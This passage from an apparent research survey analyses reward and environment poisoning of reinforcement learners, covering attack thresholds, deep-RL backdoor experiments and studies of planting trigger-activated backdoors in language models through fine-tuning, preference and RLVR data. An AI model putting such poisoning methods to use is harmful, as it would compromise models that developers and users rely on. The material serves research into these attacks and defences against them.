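In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) measured policies by their average reward per step and required the target policy to beat every other deterministic policy by a margin. They proved that the attacker only has to check the policies that differ from the target in a single state. With 100 states and two actions, that means checking 100 policies instead of $2^{100}-1$. Gradient domination for tabular policies rests on the same principle, that a policy is optimal if no change in a single state improves it.

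If the attacker changes only the rewards, each policy still visits each state as often as before, so its average reward is a linear function of the rewards and the problem is again convex. If the attacker changes the transitions, these frequencies change too. The constraints then multiply unknown transition probabilities by unknown frequencies, so the problem is generally not convex. It may also have no solution, because if every action in every state gives the same reward, no change to the transitions can make one policy better than another.

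An extended version of the work, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), covers attacks that change rewards and transitions together. The attacker's optimization problem is not convex in general here either, but it becomes convex if the attacker leaves the rewards and transitions of the target policy's actions unchanged. It then splits into a small separate problem for each state and non-target action. On a chain of 100 states, computing this restricted attack took 1.3 seconds, while approximating the unrestricted one took 273 seconds.

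The restricted attack needs larger changes. But against a learner that keeps training, the attacker no longer has to alter anything once the learner follows the target policy.

An attacker who solves the non-convex problem only approximately can still check that the target policy is the best one in the altered task. The attack may change the rewards more than necessary, but a learner that finds the optimum is still certain to learn the target policy.

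### Thresholds for tabular Q-learning

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) asked how large the changes have to be when the learner uses tabular Q-learning. Their attacker can change each reward by at most $\Delta$, but can watch the Q-table and adapt the changes during training. The altered rewards then need not belong to any fixed MDP, so the usual convergence theorem doesn't apply.

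They proved that every entry of the table nevertheless ends up within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of its correct value $Q^*$, and stays there. A change of $\Delta$ on every step adds up to at most $\Delta + \gamma\Delta + \gamma^2\Delta + \cdots$, which is this amount. Three thresholds follow. For a target policy that names one action in every state, they are

$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s\Big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - \max_{a\ne\pi^*(s)}Q^*(s,a)\Big],$$

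$$\Delta_2 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\max_s\Big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\Big],$$

$$\Delta_3 = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\max_s\Big[\max_{a\ne\pi^\dagger(s)}Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\Big]_+,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the original best policy, $\pi^\dagger$ is the target policy and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Limit on each change | What happens to the learner's greedy policy |
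|---|---|
| Below $\Delta_1$ | It ends at the original best policy, whatever the attacker does |
| Below $\Delta_2$ | It ends up differing from the target policy in at least one state |
| Above $\Delta_3$ | Some attack makes it match the target policy on all but finitely many steps |

In the stay-or-move example, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are both 0.05 and $\Delta_3$ is 0.95. The theorems don't settle what happens between these values. An attack can succeed here by raising the reward for moving and lowering the reward for staying by slightly more than 0.5 each, so $\Delta_3$ can be well above what an attack needs.

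An attack can also take a very long time to succeed. Zhang, Ma and colleagues prove the third result with an attack that doesn't use the Q-table. Their bound on its duration grows exponentially with the number of states, because $\epsilon$-greedy exploration can take that long to try every action in every state. An attack that uses the Q-table can be much faster if the attacker can make large changes to the rewards and wants particular actions in only a few states. The bound on its duration contains the factor $(|A|/\epsilon)^m$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $\epsilon$ is the exploration rate and $m$ is the number of those states. With two actions and 10% exploration, each additional target state multiplies this factor by 20.

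### A test for linear problems

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extended the calculation to linear MDPs, in which the learner describes each state-action pair by a list of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$. The expected reward at step $h$ of an episode is a weighted sum of the features, $\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle$. The transition probabilities are also linear in the features, so the Q-values are too. A table is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature.

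Their test looks for altered reward weights $\theta_h^\dagger$ that maximise a margin $\epsilon$, subject to three constraints:

$$Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) + \epsilon, \qquad \langle\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s)),\,\theta_h^\dagger-\theta_h\rangle = 0, \qquad \|\theta_h^\dagger\|_2 \le \sqrt d.$$

- The first constraint makes the target action better than every alternative by at least $\epsilon$. It applies only in states that the target policy reaches.
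- The second leaves the target policy's own rewards in those states unchanged. The attacker therefore pays nothing while the learner follows the target policy, as in Rakhsha and colleagues' restricted attack.
- The third limits the size of the altered rewards. Without it, the attacker could enlarge any positive margin indefinitely.

If the largest margin is positive, the attacker can steer any no-regret learner to the target policy while the total change to the rewards grows sublinearly, so the average change per episode shrinks towards zero. The attacker alters the reward only when the learner departs from the target policy. Because that policy is the best one under the altered rewards, a no-regret learner departs from it in a shrinking share of episodes, and each departure requires only a limited change to the rewards.

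Suppose an agent makes a single choice between driving slowly, at medium speed or fast, for rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The learner assumes that the reward is a straight-line function of speed. An attacker can make driving slowly the best choice by lowering the other two rewards to 0.2 and 0.1, which keeps the three on a straight line. But no straight line is highest in the middle, so the largest margin for medium speed is zero and the test classes this target as robust. This protection comes from the learner's limited description of the task, which would also stop an honest designer from teaching it to prefer medium speed. It covers only that target, so an attacker who only wants to keep the agent from driving fast can make it drive slowly instead.

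A positive margin means that every no-regret learner is vulnerable, but the verdict of robustness is weaker. To prove that a target is robust, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues need only one no-regret learner that no sublinear attack can steer, and they use a standard algorithm called LSVI-UCB. Other no-regret learners might still be vulnerable.

The test assumes that the attacker knows the features, rewards and transitions. An attacker who has to estimate them can use a two-stage method whose cost grows as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ episodes, under further assumptions about the learner and the data. At that rate, reducing the average cost per episode to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many episodes. If the method finds no attack, one may still exist.

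### The test on deep reinforcement learning tasks

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three control tasks and a small grid world called FrozenLake. The control tasks are not linear MDPs, so the researchers trained a neural network to produce features in which each task looked approximately linear, then applied the test to those features. They did the same for FrozenLake, although it is already a linear MDP because its states and actions can be listed in a table. For each task, they collected 100 versions that the test classed as attackable and 100 that it classed as robust, and attacked each version for up to 20,000 episodes.

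For each attack, they checked whether the attacker's changes to the rewards tapered off relative to a straight line fitted to the early changes, and whether the victim showed the target behaviour, such as running backwards on HalfCheetah or climbing the wrong hill on MountainCar. The table gives the percentage of versions in which the result matched the prediction.

| Task | Attackable: spending tapered off | Attackable: target behaviour appeared | Robust: spending did not taper off | Robust: target behaviour did not appear |
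|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100 | 98 | 100 | 93 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 100 | 94 | 91 |
| MountainCar | 100 | 98 | 92 | 88 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 97 | 95 | 93 |

The predictions were therefore nearly always right, though 7% to 12% of the attacks on "robust" versions still produced the target behaviour. The criterion for a successful attack was sometimes loose. On FrozenLake, an attack counted as successful if the agent failed to reach its goal, which can also happen when an agent has learned badly.

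The labels "attackable" and "robust" describe the learned features rather than the task. The feature network turns out differently each time it is trained, so the same benchmark can be attackable in one run and robust in the next. To get enough examples of both, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues repeatedly retrained the network, stopping early and adjusting its settings by hand. Some "robust" versions may therefore just have had poor features. They warn that the labels may not be guaranteed to hold in the original, non-linear environment.

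They also used artificial linear problems to check how errors in the inputs affect the test. With substantial noise in the reward weights, the test's result stayed correct in at least 98% of clear cases, but in only 60% of cases where the true margin was close to zero. Even a small amount of noise in the features, which an attacker or defender would have to estimate in practice, often reversed the result.

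### The argument from local optima

Except for the thresholds, which come from an analysis of Q-learning itself, these calculations rely on the learner finding the best policy for the altered rewards. The argument that local optima can make them wrong has five premises:

1. The calculation identifies the best policy under the altered rewards and assumes that the learner will adopt it.
2. The learner makes small improvements and stops when it finds no more.
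3. Under the altered rewards there are suboptimal places to stop, and some starting points lead to them.
4. Tampering moves the borders between basins of attraction, and a border can move past a starting point without the best policy changing, or the reverse.
5. The learner starts where such a movement matters.

If all five hold, the calculation can wrongly predict that a weak attack will fail or that a strong one will succeed.

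The first premise fairly describes the work by Ma, Rakhsha, Aguilar Escamilla and their colleagues, who state their assumptions about the learner openly. The second fits policy-gradient methods, but not tabular Q-learning with enough exploration or algorithms such as LSVI-UCB that deliberately explore actions whose value estimates are uncertain. The third is false for tabular policies when training episodes can start in any state, but true for some restricted policy classes. Whether the last two hold depends on the task and the run.

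Even if all five premises hold, the result may still be predictable, because someone who knows the altered objective, the starting point and the update rule can calculate the learner's path step by step. The argument shows that knowing the best policy alone is not enough to predict the result, but it doesn't show whether anyone has the other information.

### Tampering with the two-state problem

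The two-state problem that DeWeese and Qu used is small enough to check the fourth and fifth premises exactly. They did not study tampering, but it is easy to add. The agent receives a penalty of 2 for changing sides, 1 for staying on the left and 0 for staying on the right, and it goes right with probability $\theta$ from either side. As before, $\gamma$ is 0.8 and the agent starts on the left 60% of the time.

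Suppose an attacker raises the cost of changing sides from 2 to $k$. The first step then costs $0.6 + 0.4k + (0.2k-0.6)\theta$ on average, and each later step costs $1 + (2k-2)\theta - (2k-1)\theta^2$. The later steps have a total discount weight of 4, so the objective is

$$J(\theta) = 4.6 + 0.4k + (8.2k-8.6)\,\theta - (8k-4)\,\theta^2.$$

This is still an upside-down parabola. Its peak, which separates the two basins, is at

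$$\theta = \frac{8.2k-8.6}{16k-8}.$$

Always going left costs $4.6+0.4k$ and always going right costs $0.6k$. Always going right is therefore the best policy in the family until $k$ reaches 23.

| Cost of changing sides | Border between basins | Best policy in the family | Result from $\theta = 0.33$ | From $\theta = 0.5$ | From $\theta = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.325 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
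| 2.1 | 0.337 | Right | Left | Right | Right |
| 10 | 0.483 | Right | Left | Right | Right |
| 30 | 0.503 | Left | Left | Left | Right |
| 100 | 0.510 | Left | Left | Left | Right |

Exact gradient descent from $\theta = 0.33$ learns to always go right when the cost of changing sides is 2, and to always go left when it is 2.1. This change raises the final policy's cost, measured with the original costs, from 1.2 to 5.4. The best policy does not change until the attacker has raised the cost of changing sides more than elevenfold, so the fourth premise holds here.

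An even smaller change, to $k = 2.05$, is enough to move the border to 0.331, so the run from 0.33 ends on the left. For tabular Q-learning on the same problem, $\Delta_1$ is 0.06, so an attacker who can change each reward by at most 0.05 could not prevent it from learning to always go right. To make "always left" the best policy in the restricted family, an attacker would have to change at least one of the four costs by 0.42 or more. If the policy can choose freely in each state, that minimum rises to 0.6.

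The calculation can also fail in the other direction, by predicting that an attack will succeed when it has no effect on the policy the learner ends with. However large $k$ becomes, the border never passes 0.5125, so a run that starts at 0.6 always learns to go right. This happens even at $k = 100$, where going right costs 60 and always going left would cost only 44.6.

The fifth premise is much harder to satisfy. Raising the cost from 2 to 2.1 changes the final policy only for starting points between 0.325 and 0.337, about 1.2% of the possible range. From a random policy, $\theta = 0.5$, the final policy changes at exactly $k = 23$, as the calculation predicts. This happens because the objective is a parabola, whose peak is halfway between the two ends precisely when the ends are equally good.

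A learner that estimates its gradient from samples would be less predictable near the border. Starting from $\theta = 0.33$, it could drift to either side even without an attack, because the original border is only 0.005 away. Slight tampering with the rewards would then change the probability of each result but not determine which one occurs.

### Moving rewards in time

An attacker can sometimes change what a learner ends up doing without changing how policies rank by return. Reward shaping, which researchers normally use to speed up training, adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel, except for one that depends only on the starting state, so the ranking stays the same.

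Ma and colleagues used the stay-or-move example to compare shaping with their attack. They set $\Phi$ to the value of each state, which made the reward 0 for staying and −1 for moving. Their tabular learner still learned to stay, and its Q-values converged after one round instead of gradually.

When states share values, shaping can change the outcome of learning as well as its speed. In Young and Sutton's reward-order problems, approximate policy iteration always finds the better path if the left path gives rewards of −1 then +1 and the right path gives +3 then −1. Without discounting, both orders are reversed if $\Phi$ is 2 in the second state on the left path, −4 in the second state on the right path and 0 elsewhere. The algorithm then always chooses the worse path. Every policy's return is unchanged, so a calculation based on returns would show no effect from the tampering.

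### Learners to which the calculation applies

All these failures involve learners without a global guarantee, and optimum-based analysis never promised anything about them. For a learner that does have one, the analysis remains valid, and the attacker may not even need to know which algorithm it uses. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that if the target policy is best by a margin $\epsilon$ in the altered task, the expected share of steps on which the learner departs from it is at most

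$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\epsilon\, T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] + 2\,\|V\|_\infty\Big).$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, regret is the learner's total shortfall against the best policy, $\|V\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute state value, measured relative to the average reward, and $\mu_{\max}$ is a visiting frequency that cannot exceed 1. Neither the starting point nor the shape of the objective appears in the bound.

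Rakhsha and colleagues tested this on a four-state chain with UCRL, an exploring algorithm whose average regret is known to shrink. UCRL departed from the target policy less and less often, although the attacker did not use the algorithm's details. In the extended version of the paper, UCRL did the same, but the frequency of a Q-learner's departures levelled off because it kept taking random actions at a fixed rate.

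The guarantee may take a long time to become useful. If regret grows as $50\sqrt T$ and the margin is 0.1, the bound still allows departures on about 5% of steps after 100 million steps. Tabular softmax policy gradient also reaches the best policy eventually, but on Li and colleagues' chain it would take far longer than any real training run. If either learner were stopped early, it could have a policy that the calculation did not predict, even without any local optimum.

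In the two-state problem, the calculation is correct if the policy can choose separately on each side. Exact gradient ascent then finds the best policy from every starting point. The best policy is to always go right when $k$ is below 5 and to stay on the starting side when $k$ is above 5. No value of $k$ makes "always left" the best policy, so an attacker who can only raise the penalty for changing sides cannot teach it to this learner. The restricted policy that starts at $\theta = 0.33$ learns "always left" after $k$ increases by 0.05.

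## What poisoning experiments on neural networks show

Published attacks on neural networks usually succeed in almost every training run. If local optima made attacks hard to predict, the same attack would often end differently from one run to the next. Perhaps an attacker who sends a strong, consistent signal can ignore the finer details of training, or perhaps researchers run too few seeds and publish too few failures for the variation to show. Both explanations have some support, because the same attack can be reliable at full strength and erratic when it is weaker.

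### Lowering an agent's score

*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) studies an attacker who tries to make the agent's best policy perform as poorly as possible. The attacker sees each state, action and reward, but does not know the learning algorithm or how the environment works. It can alter only a small share of the rewards, each by a limited amount. The experiments attacked two variants of DQN on four simple control tasks, and PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC on four simulated robots, with ten runs for each setting.

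The two main attacks use a randomly generated policy. One penalises the agent for acting like that policy, and the other for acting differently from it. Both usually did much more damage than altering rewards at random times. The table shows the average return of the best policy on Hopper, the one-legged robot, when the attacker penalised actions similar to the random policy's. Without an attack, SAC reached 3,496 and TD3 reached 3,502.

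| Share of rewards the attacker may alter | SAC: average (spread) | TD3: average (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,463 (125) | 3,443 (133) |
| 0.5% | 3,335 (165) | 2,845 (895) |
| 1% | 2,220 (1,134) | 159 (286) |
| 2% | 55 (113) | 23 (49) |

The paper calls the spread a variance, but it is probably a standard deviation. A variance of 1,134 would mean a standard deviation of about 34 points across the ten SAC runs, which is implausibly small for an attack that is only half working.

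On this reading, the attack consistently fails when it is weak and consistently succeeds when it is strong, while results vary between runs at intermediate strengths. Two basins of attraction could produce this pattern, but so could the attacker's limited allowance. Once the allowance runs out, the rewards return to normal and the agent can recover, so a run's outcome could depend on whether the agent settled before then. The attacker's random policy may also have been a better choice in some runs than in others.

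More tampering did not always do more damage. When the attacker penalised different actions instead, raising the tampered share from 1% to 2% increased the average return from 2,224 to 2,901 for SAC and from 963 to 1,501 for TD3. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, these differences are about 1.7 and 2.4 standard errors, so chance could easily explain the first and might explain the second.

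Xu and colleagues predict the damage by assuming that the learner nearly always finds a policy close to the best one for the altered rewards. They suggest that this assumption may have failed on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task where their attacks did little harm to one DQN variant, but they did not test this explanation.

### Backdoors that succeed in every run

A backdoor attacker usually wants the trigger to make the agent take one target action. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, assumed that the attacker has broken into the machine that trains the agent. After each episode, the attacker can alter a few of the recorded observations and rewards before the learner uses them. They tested the attack on PPO agents in six environments: two Atari games, a racing game, a motorway-merging task, a simulated robot car and a Bitcoin-trading task.

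Their attack had an average success rate of 100% over three seeds in each of the six environments. The success rate is the probability that the agent takes the target action when the trigger appears. Depending on the environment, one older attack averaged between 57% and 99.8%, and the other between 0.2% and 99.3%.

The older attacks give a fixed bonus for the target action and a fixed penalty for any other. Rathbun and colleagues constructed a task in which this fails if the discount factor is above 0.5. However large the bonus is, another action has a higher return, so a perfect learner would ignore the trigger. SleeperNets instead adapts its changes to the situation, so that the target action is always best in the altered task. Its success and the failure of fixed bonuses in the constructed task both fit predictions based on the best policy.

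The 100% figures come from the best of several settings for the size of the reward changes. An appendix gives results for 36 combinations of settings, some deliberately weak. The average success rate was at least 97% in 25 of them, but for some of the others the rate varied widely between seeds. With only three runs, the average and standard deviation can be enough to recover the individual results. For example, if three success rates average 66.7% with a standard deviation of 57.7 points, two must be 100% and the third 0%.

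| Environment | Average success | Standard deviation | Individual runs, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin trading | 66.7% | 57.7 | 100%, 100%, 0% |
| Car Racing | 73.7% | 45.6 | 100%, 100%, 21% |
| Q*bert | 76.2% | 41.2 | 100%, 100%, 29% |
| Highway Merge | 78.0% | 38.0 | 100%, 100%, 34% |

In each of these cases, two runs learned the backdoor completely and one mostly did not. One would expect this if training started near the border between two basins. But the third run may only have been slower, because the policy gradient is small for an action that the agent rarely takes. Training the failed agents for longer would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

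The attacker also monitors the agent, pausing the poisoning while the agent obeys the trigger every time and resuming if the agent stops obeying. This feedback can correct a run that drifts away from the backdoor, so the attacker does not have to predict how training will go.

### Keeping the rewards within their normal range

SleeperNets can require rewards far outside the range a task normally produces. Many training programs clip such rewards, and a defender could easily spot them. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) therefore limits attackers to the range of rewards the environment has already produced.

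This limit can defeat an attack. For example, an agent may have a choice between the target action, which ends the episode, and another action, which leads to a reward of 1 on every later step. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can make the target action worth at most 1. The other action is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the target action is the worse choice whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

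Forcing the agent to try the target action more often does not help the attack either, because it doesn't change the action's value. The attack fails here because of the altered objective, and better optimisation would make the failure more certain.

The experiments used PPO in seven environments, with five seeds each. The table compares SleeperNets under the new limit with the paper's new attack, Q-Incept, which can also alter the agent's recorded actions. The larger dose poisons between 1.3 and 3 times as many time steps as the smaller one.

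| Environment | SleeperNets, smaller dose | SleeperNets, larger dose | Q-Incept, larger dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 20% ± 4 | 56% ± 39 | 100% ± 0 |
| Frogger | 46% ± 9 | 0% ± 0 | 100% ± 0 |
| Pacman | 43% ± 41 | 11% ± 7 | 100% ± 0 |
| Breakout | 100% ± 0 | 100% ± 0 | 100% ± 0 |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 0% ± 0 | 0.1% ± 0.1 | 93% ± 15 |
| Highway Merge | 1.5% ± 0.8 | 1.5% ± 0.5 | 62% ± 23 |
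| Safety Car | 84% ± 13 | 87% ± 29 | 100% ± 0 |

The strangest result was on Frogger, where tripling the amount of poison reduced SleeperNets' success rate from 46% to zero, a much larger difference than the variation between seeds. The success rate of TrojDRL, an older attack, fell from 44% to 4%. Since both attacks failed in the same way, bad luck with seeds is an unlikely explanation.

Rathbun and colleagues don't explain this drop. More poisoned steps may have given the agents enough data to learn that the target action was a bad choice even under the altered rewards. With fewer poisoned steps, the backdoor may have partly succeeded because the agents learned poorly. If so, the best policy under the altered rewards would predict the result more accurately when more steps are poisoned.

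Q-Incept was also less reliable at the smaller dose. On Pacman, its success rate averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 46 points, whereas it reached 100% in every run at the larger dose.

### An attack that leaves the rewards alone

An attacker can create a strong signal without changing the rewards. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the attacker develops a simulator that other people use for training. The attacker can neither see nor change the rewards, but controls how the simulator responds to the agent's actions. The attacker alters these responses when the trigger appears, so that every optimal policy includes the target action. The paper proves this on the assumption that acting at random is never optimal in the original task.

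The attack had these success rates on simulated robots, with PPO and five seeds. An action counted as a success if it came within a set distance of the target.

| Simulated robot | New attack | SleeperNets, adapted | TrojDRL, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 92.4% ± 1.1 | 3.3% ± 1.9 | 20.3% ± 2.1 |
| Hopper | 94.1% ± 2.1 | 7.5% ± 3.2 | 25.6% ± 3.9 |
| Reacher | 98.5% ± 0.1 | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 65.5% ± 1.3 |

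On Hopper, PPO produced nearly the same backdoor success in every run, even though small updates can sharply reduce a Hopper policy's return. SleeperNets and TrojDRL also performed consistently, but badly. Rathbun and colleagues had to create their own adaptations of both attacks for continuous actions, so a better adaptation might have worked.

On four Atari games, the new attack's average success rate was between 97.6% and 99.9%. The paper also reports that SleeperNets succeeded every time on these games when the attacker had full control of the rewards. The 2025 experiments used the same games, target actions and learning algorithm but bounded the rewards, and SleeperNets failed completely on Frogger at the larger dose. Allowing extreme rewards affected success far more than the random seed did.

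### Poison in successive stages of language-model training

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, and an attack on one stage can depend on what happened in an earlier one. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who want a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, it learns from human preferences, either through PPO, which trains it against a reward model, or through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate reward model.

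The experiments used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in the first stage was enough to raise the attack's success rate above 90%. Clean preference training with PPO or DPO then reduced it to nearly zero. Poisoning only the reward model's data also had almost no effect after PPO. But poisoning both stages produced a strong backdoor in every model except the smallest.

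The same poisoned reward model therefore gave different results from different starting policies. This looks like good evidence for separate basins, but PPO's usual penalty for moving away from the starting model offers a simpler explanation. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy for the penalised objective satisfies

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

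Sanderson and colleagues used $\beta = 0.3$. Suppose the poisoned reward model scores every harmful answer one point higher than every refusal. This multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by $e^{1/0.3}$, or about 28. A model that starts with a 0.1% chance of complying ends at 2.7%, and one that starts at 90% ends at 99.6%. Because the starting model is part of the objective, the two would end up with different policies even if training always found the global optimum. A clean model may also comply too rarely for PPO to learn from the reward for complying.

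With DPO, the effects of poisoning the two stages added up. In the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the preference data gave a success rate of 92.8%, while poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference data gave 100%. This is a difference of 18 of the 250 test prompts. Without repeated training runs, it is hard to know how much of it comes from splitting the poison and how much from ordinary variation.

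### Why two studies disagree about RLVR

Sanderson and colleagues did not test GRPO with verifiable rewards. In an appendix, they argue that it is essentially robust to poisoned preference data, because a program checks the answers and training uses no human preference labels. Two months earlier, Guo, Shi and colleagues had shown in *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) that an attacker can instead plant a backdoor through the training prompts.

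The attacker adds about 200 prompts to the training data, around 2% of the total, and does not change the verifier. The experiments used GRPO to train five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and coding problems. When the trigger was present, success rates rose from 9.0–24.6% in the original models to 60.5–76.3% after poisoned training. Performance on the ordinary tasks hardly changed.

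The two studies are compatible because they consider different ways to attack training. RLVR has no preference labels to tamper with, but its prompts may still come from strangers, and the verifier can work as intended while rewarding behaviour the developer did not want. The studies also agree that reward models are hard to exploit on their own. Guo and colleagues compared backdoors planted through supervised fine-tuning, PPO with a poisoned reward model, and RLVR. The reward-model attack was the weakest.

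Their success rates can be higher than the share of answers that are harmful, because an attack counts as successful if at least one of eight sampled answers is harmful. If every prompt had the same chance of a harmful answer, a 70% success rate would require only a 14% chance per answer. If some prompts always produced harmful answers and the others never did, the average chance per answer could be as high as 70%.

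Guo and colleagues also found that the original models sometimes gave harmful answers if sampled often enough. During poisoned training, these answers gradually became more common. Because reinforcement learning could amplify these answers from the start, the attacker did not have to lead the model across a region without reward.

The backdoor's success rate stayed about the same when the amount of clean training data changed but the number of poisoned prompts did not, so adding clean data did little to weaken the backdoor.

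### When random rewards improve a model

Incorrect rewards can also help a model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave its answers random rewards. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding incorrect answers raised the score by 24.1 points. Random and incorrect rewards often did little for models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

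A random reward makes every policy equally good. The objective is flat and the ordinary policy gradient is zero on average, so calculating the best policy doesn't predict what training will do. Shao and colleagues traced the model's improvement under random rewards to clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO put on each update. With random rewards, clipping tends to favour answers that the model already gives often. In this Qwen model, it increased the use of computer code in reasoning, which was associated with higher accuracy. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model. The update rule set the direction of training, and no local optimum was involved.

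In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation. They found signs that Qwen2.5 had already seen many of the benchmark's problems before reinforcement learning. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave consistent improvements. Leakage may not be the whole explanation, because *Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes a mechanism by which random rewards could help even without it. In either case, a developer who watched only the benchmark score could miss that the rewards were wrong.

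### How far to trust the success rates

At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes in three runs rule out only failure rates above 63%. All 18 headline runs of SleeperNets succeeded, but the researchers chose the best settings after seeing the results. If they had chosen the settings in advance and the runs were comparable, 18 successes would rule out failure rates above 15%. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 studies of backdoors in PPO agents come from the same research group, which was comparing its own new attacks with older ones. For language models, the main results are single success rates, reported without the spread across seeds.

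Even so, hidden failures are unlikely to explain everything. Strong attacks that altered rewards, records or simulators worked with very little variation on games and simulated robots. Failures that random seeds do not explain often have a visible cause in the objective, such as a limit on the rewards. The first reading therefore fits strong attacks better, while the second fits weaker ones, whose variation goes unreported when a paper gives only its best setting.

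None of these experiments shows that a failed attack ended at a local optimum. Researchers could check by taking an agent that has learned the backdoor and continuing to train it under a weak attack that failed in another run. If it kept the backdoor and earned more altered reward than the agent from that run, the latter must have stopped at a worse policy. If that agent still did not improve after longer training with more exploration, a local optimum would be a more likely explanation than a small gradient or a lack of data.

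## Defences trained and tested against an adversary that also learns

The learners in those poisoning experiments took no precautions. A designer who expects trouble can train the policy against an adversary that learns at the same time. The learner adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to raise the return, and the adversary adjusts its own parameters $\omega$ to lower it:

$$\max_\theta \min_\omega J(\theta,\omega).$$

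The designer decides what the adversary may do. In one common version, a robot carries out the blend $(1-\delta)a + \delta a'$, where $a$ is the learner's action, $a'$ is the adversary's, and $\delta$ is a small number such as 0.1. Designers hope a policy trained this way will also cope with a heavier load or a slippery floor.

### Two players on one landscape

A single learner that follows the exact gradient in small enough steps raises $J$ with each step, so it cannot cycle. With two players, each player's step changes the function the other is optimising. Training would naturally end at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices at which neither player can do better by changing alone. Classical theorems guarantee that one exists if both players choose from closed, bounded, convex sets and $J$ is concave in $\theta$ and convex in $\omega$, but reinforcement-learning objectives rarely have this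 shape.

Without it, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose the learner chooses $\theta$ and the adversary chooses $\omega$, both between −1 and 1, and the learner earns $(\theta-\omega)^2$. The adversary can hold the return to 0 by copying the learner's choice, but the learner can then earn at least 1 by moving to the far end of the range, so one of them always has a reason to change its choice. An equilibrium exists only if the learner may randomise. If it picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, it earns $1+\omega^2$ on average, and the adversary's best reply is $\omega=0$.

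Gradient play can also miss an equilibrium that does exist. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, give an example in which both players choose a number between −2 and 2 and the learner's return is

$$f(\theta,\omega) = \theta^2\omega^2 - \theta\omega.$$

The only equilibrium is $(0,0)$, with a return of 0. The two slopes are $\omega(2\theta\omega-1)$ and $\theta(2\theta\omega-1)$, so both are also zero wherever $\theta\omega = 0.5$, where the return is −0.25. At $(0.5, 1)$, for instance, the learner could earn 0 by moving to $\theta = 0$, or 6 by moving to $\theta = -2$. It stays because its return is at a minimum with respect to $\theta$, where the slope is zero.

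If both players move continuously along their gradients, $\theta^2+\omega^2$ stays constant, so they circle the equilibrium. A circle with a radius between 1 and 2 crosses the curve $\theta\omega=0.5$, where the players stop. From $(1,1)$ they end near $(1.37, 0.37)$. A circle with a radius below 1 never meets the curve, so the players keep circling forever. The paper describes runs that start near the equilibrium as converging to it, but its own proof rules this out for continuous movement. If the players take simultaneous steps of finite size, each step moves them slightly outwards. In the paper's simulations, the extragradient method, which updates each player using gradients computed one step ahead, did better near the equilibrium. Using the exact curvature does not help, because Newton's method keeps the product $\theta\omega$ at its starting value.

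### Adding noise to both players

Kamalaruban and colleagues look for an equilibrium between randomised players, each of which draws its parameters from a probability distribution. A program cannot store a distribution over every possible setting of a network's weights, so it samples from one by adding noise to its gradient steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta J + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi.$$

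Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\xi$ is Gaussian noise and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the noise. The adversary uses the same update with the sign of its gradient reversed. Each player takes several of these steps against a fixed copy of the other, then moves part of the way towards a running average of the points it visited.

The paper proves that noisy steps leave the curve on which gradient play stops. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, two steps from $(0.5,1)$ reduce the expected value of $\theta\omega$ from 0.5 to about 0.489. The paper describes this as getting closer to the equilibrium, which overstates the result because a product can shrink while one of its factors grows.

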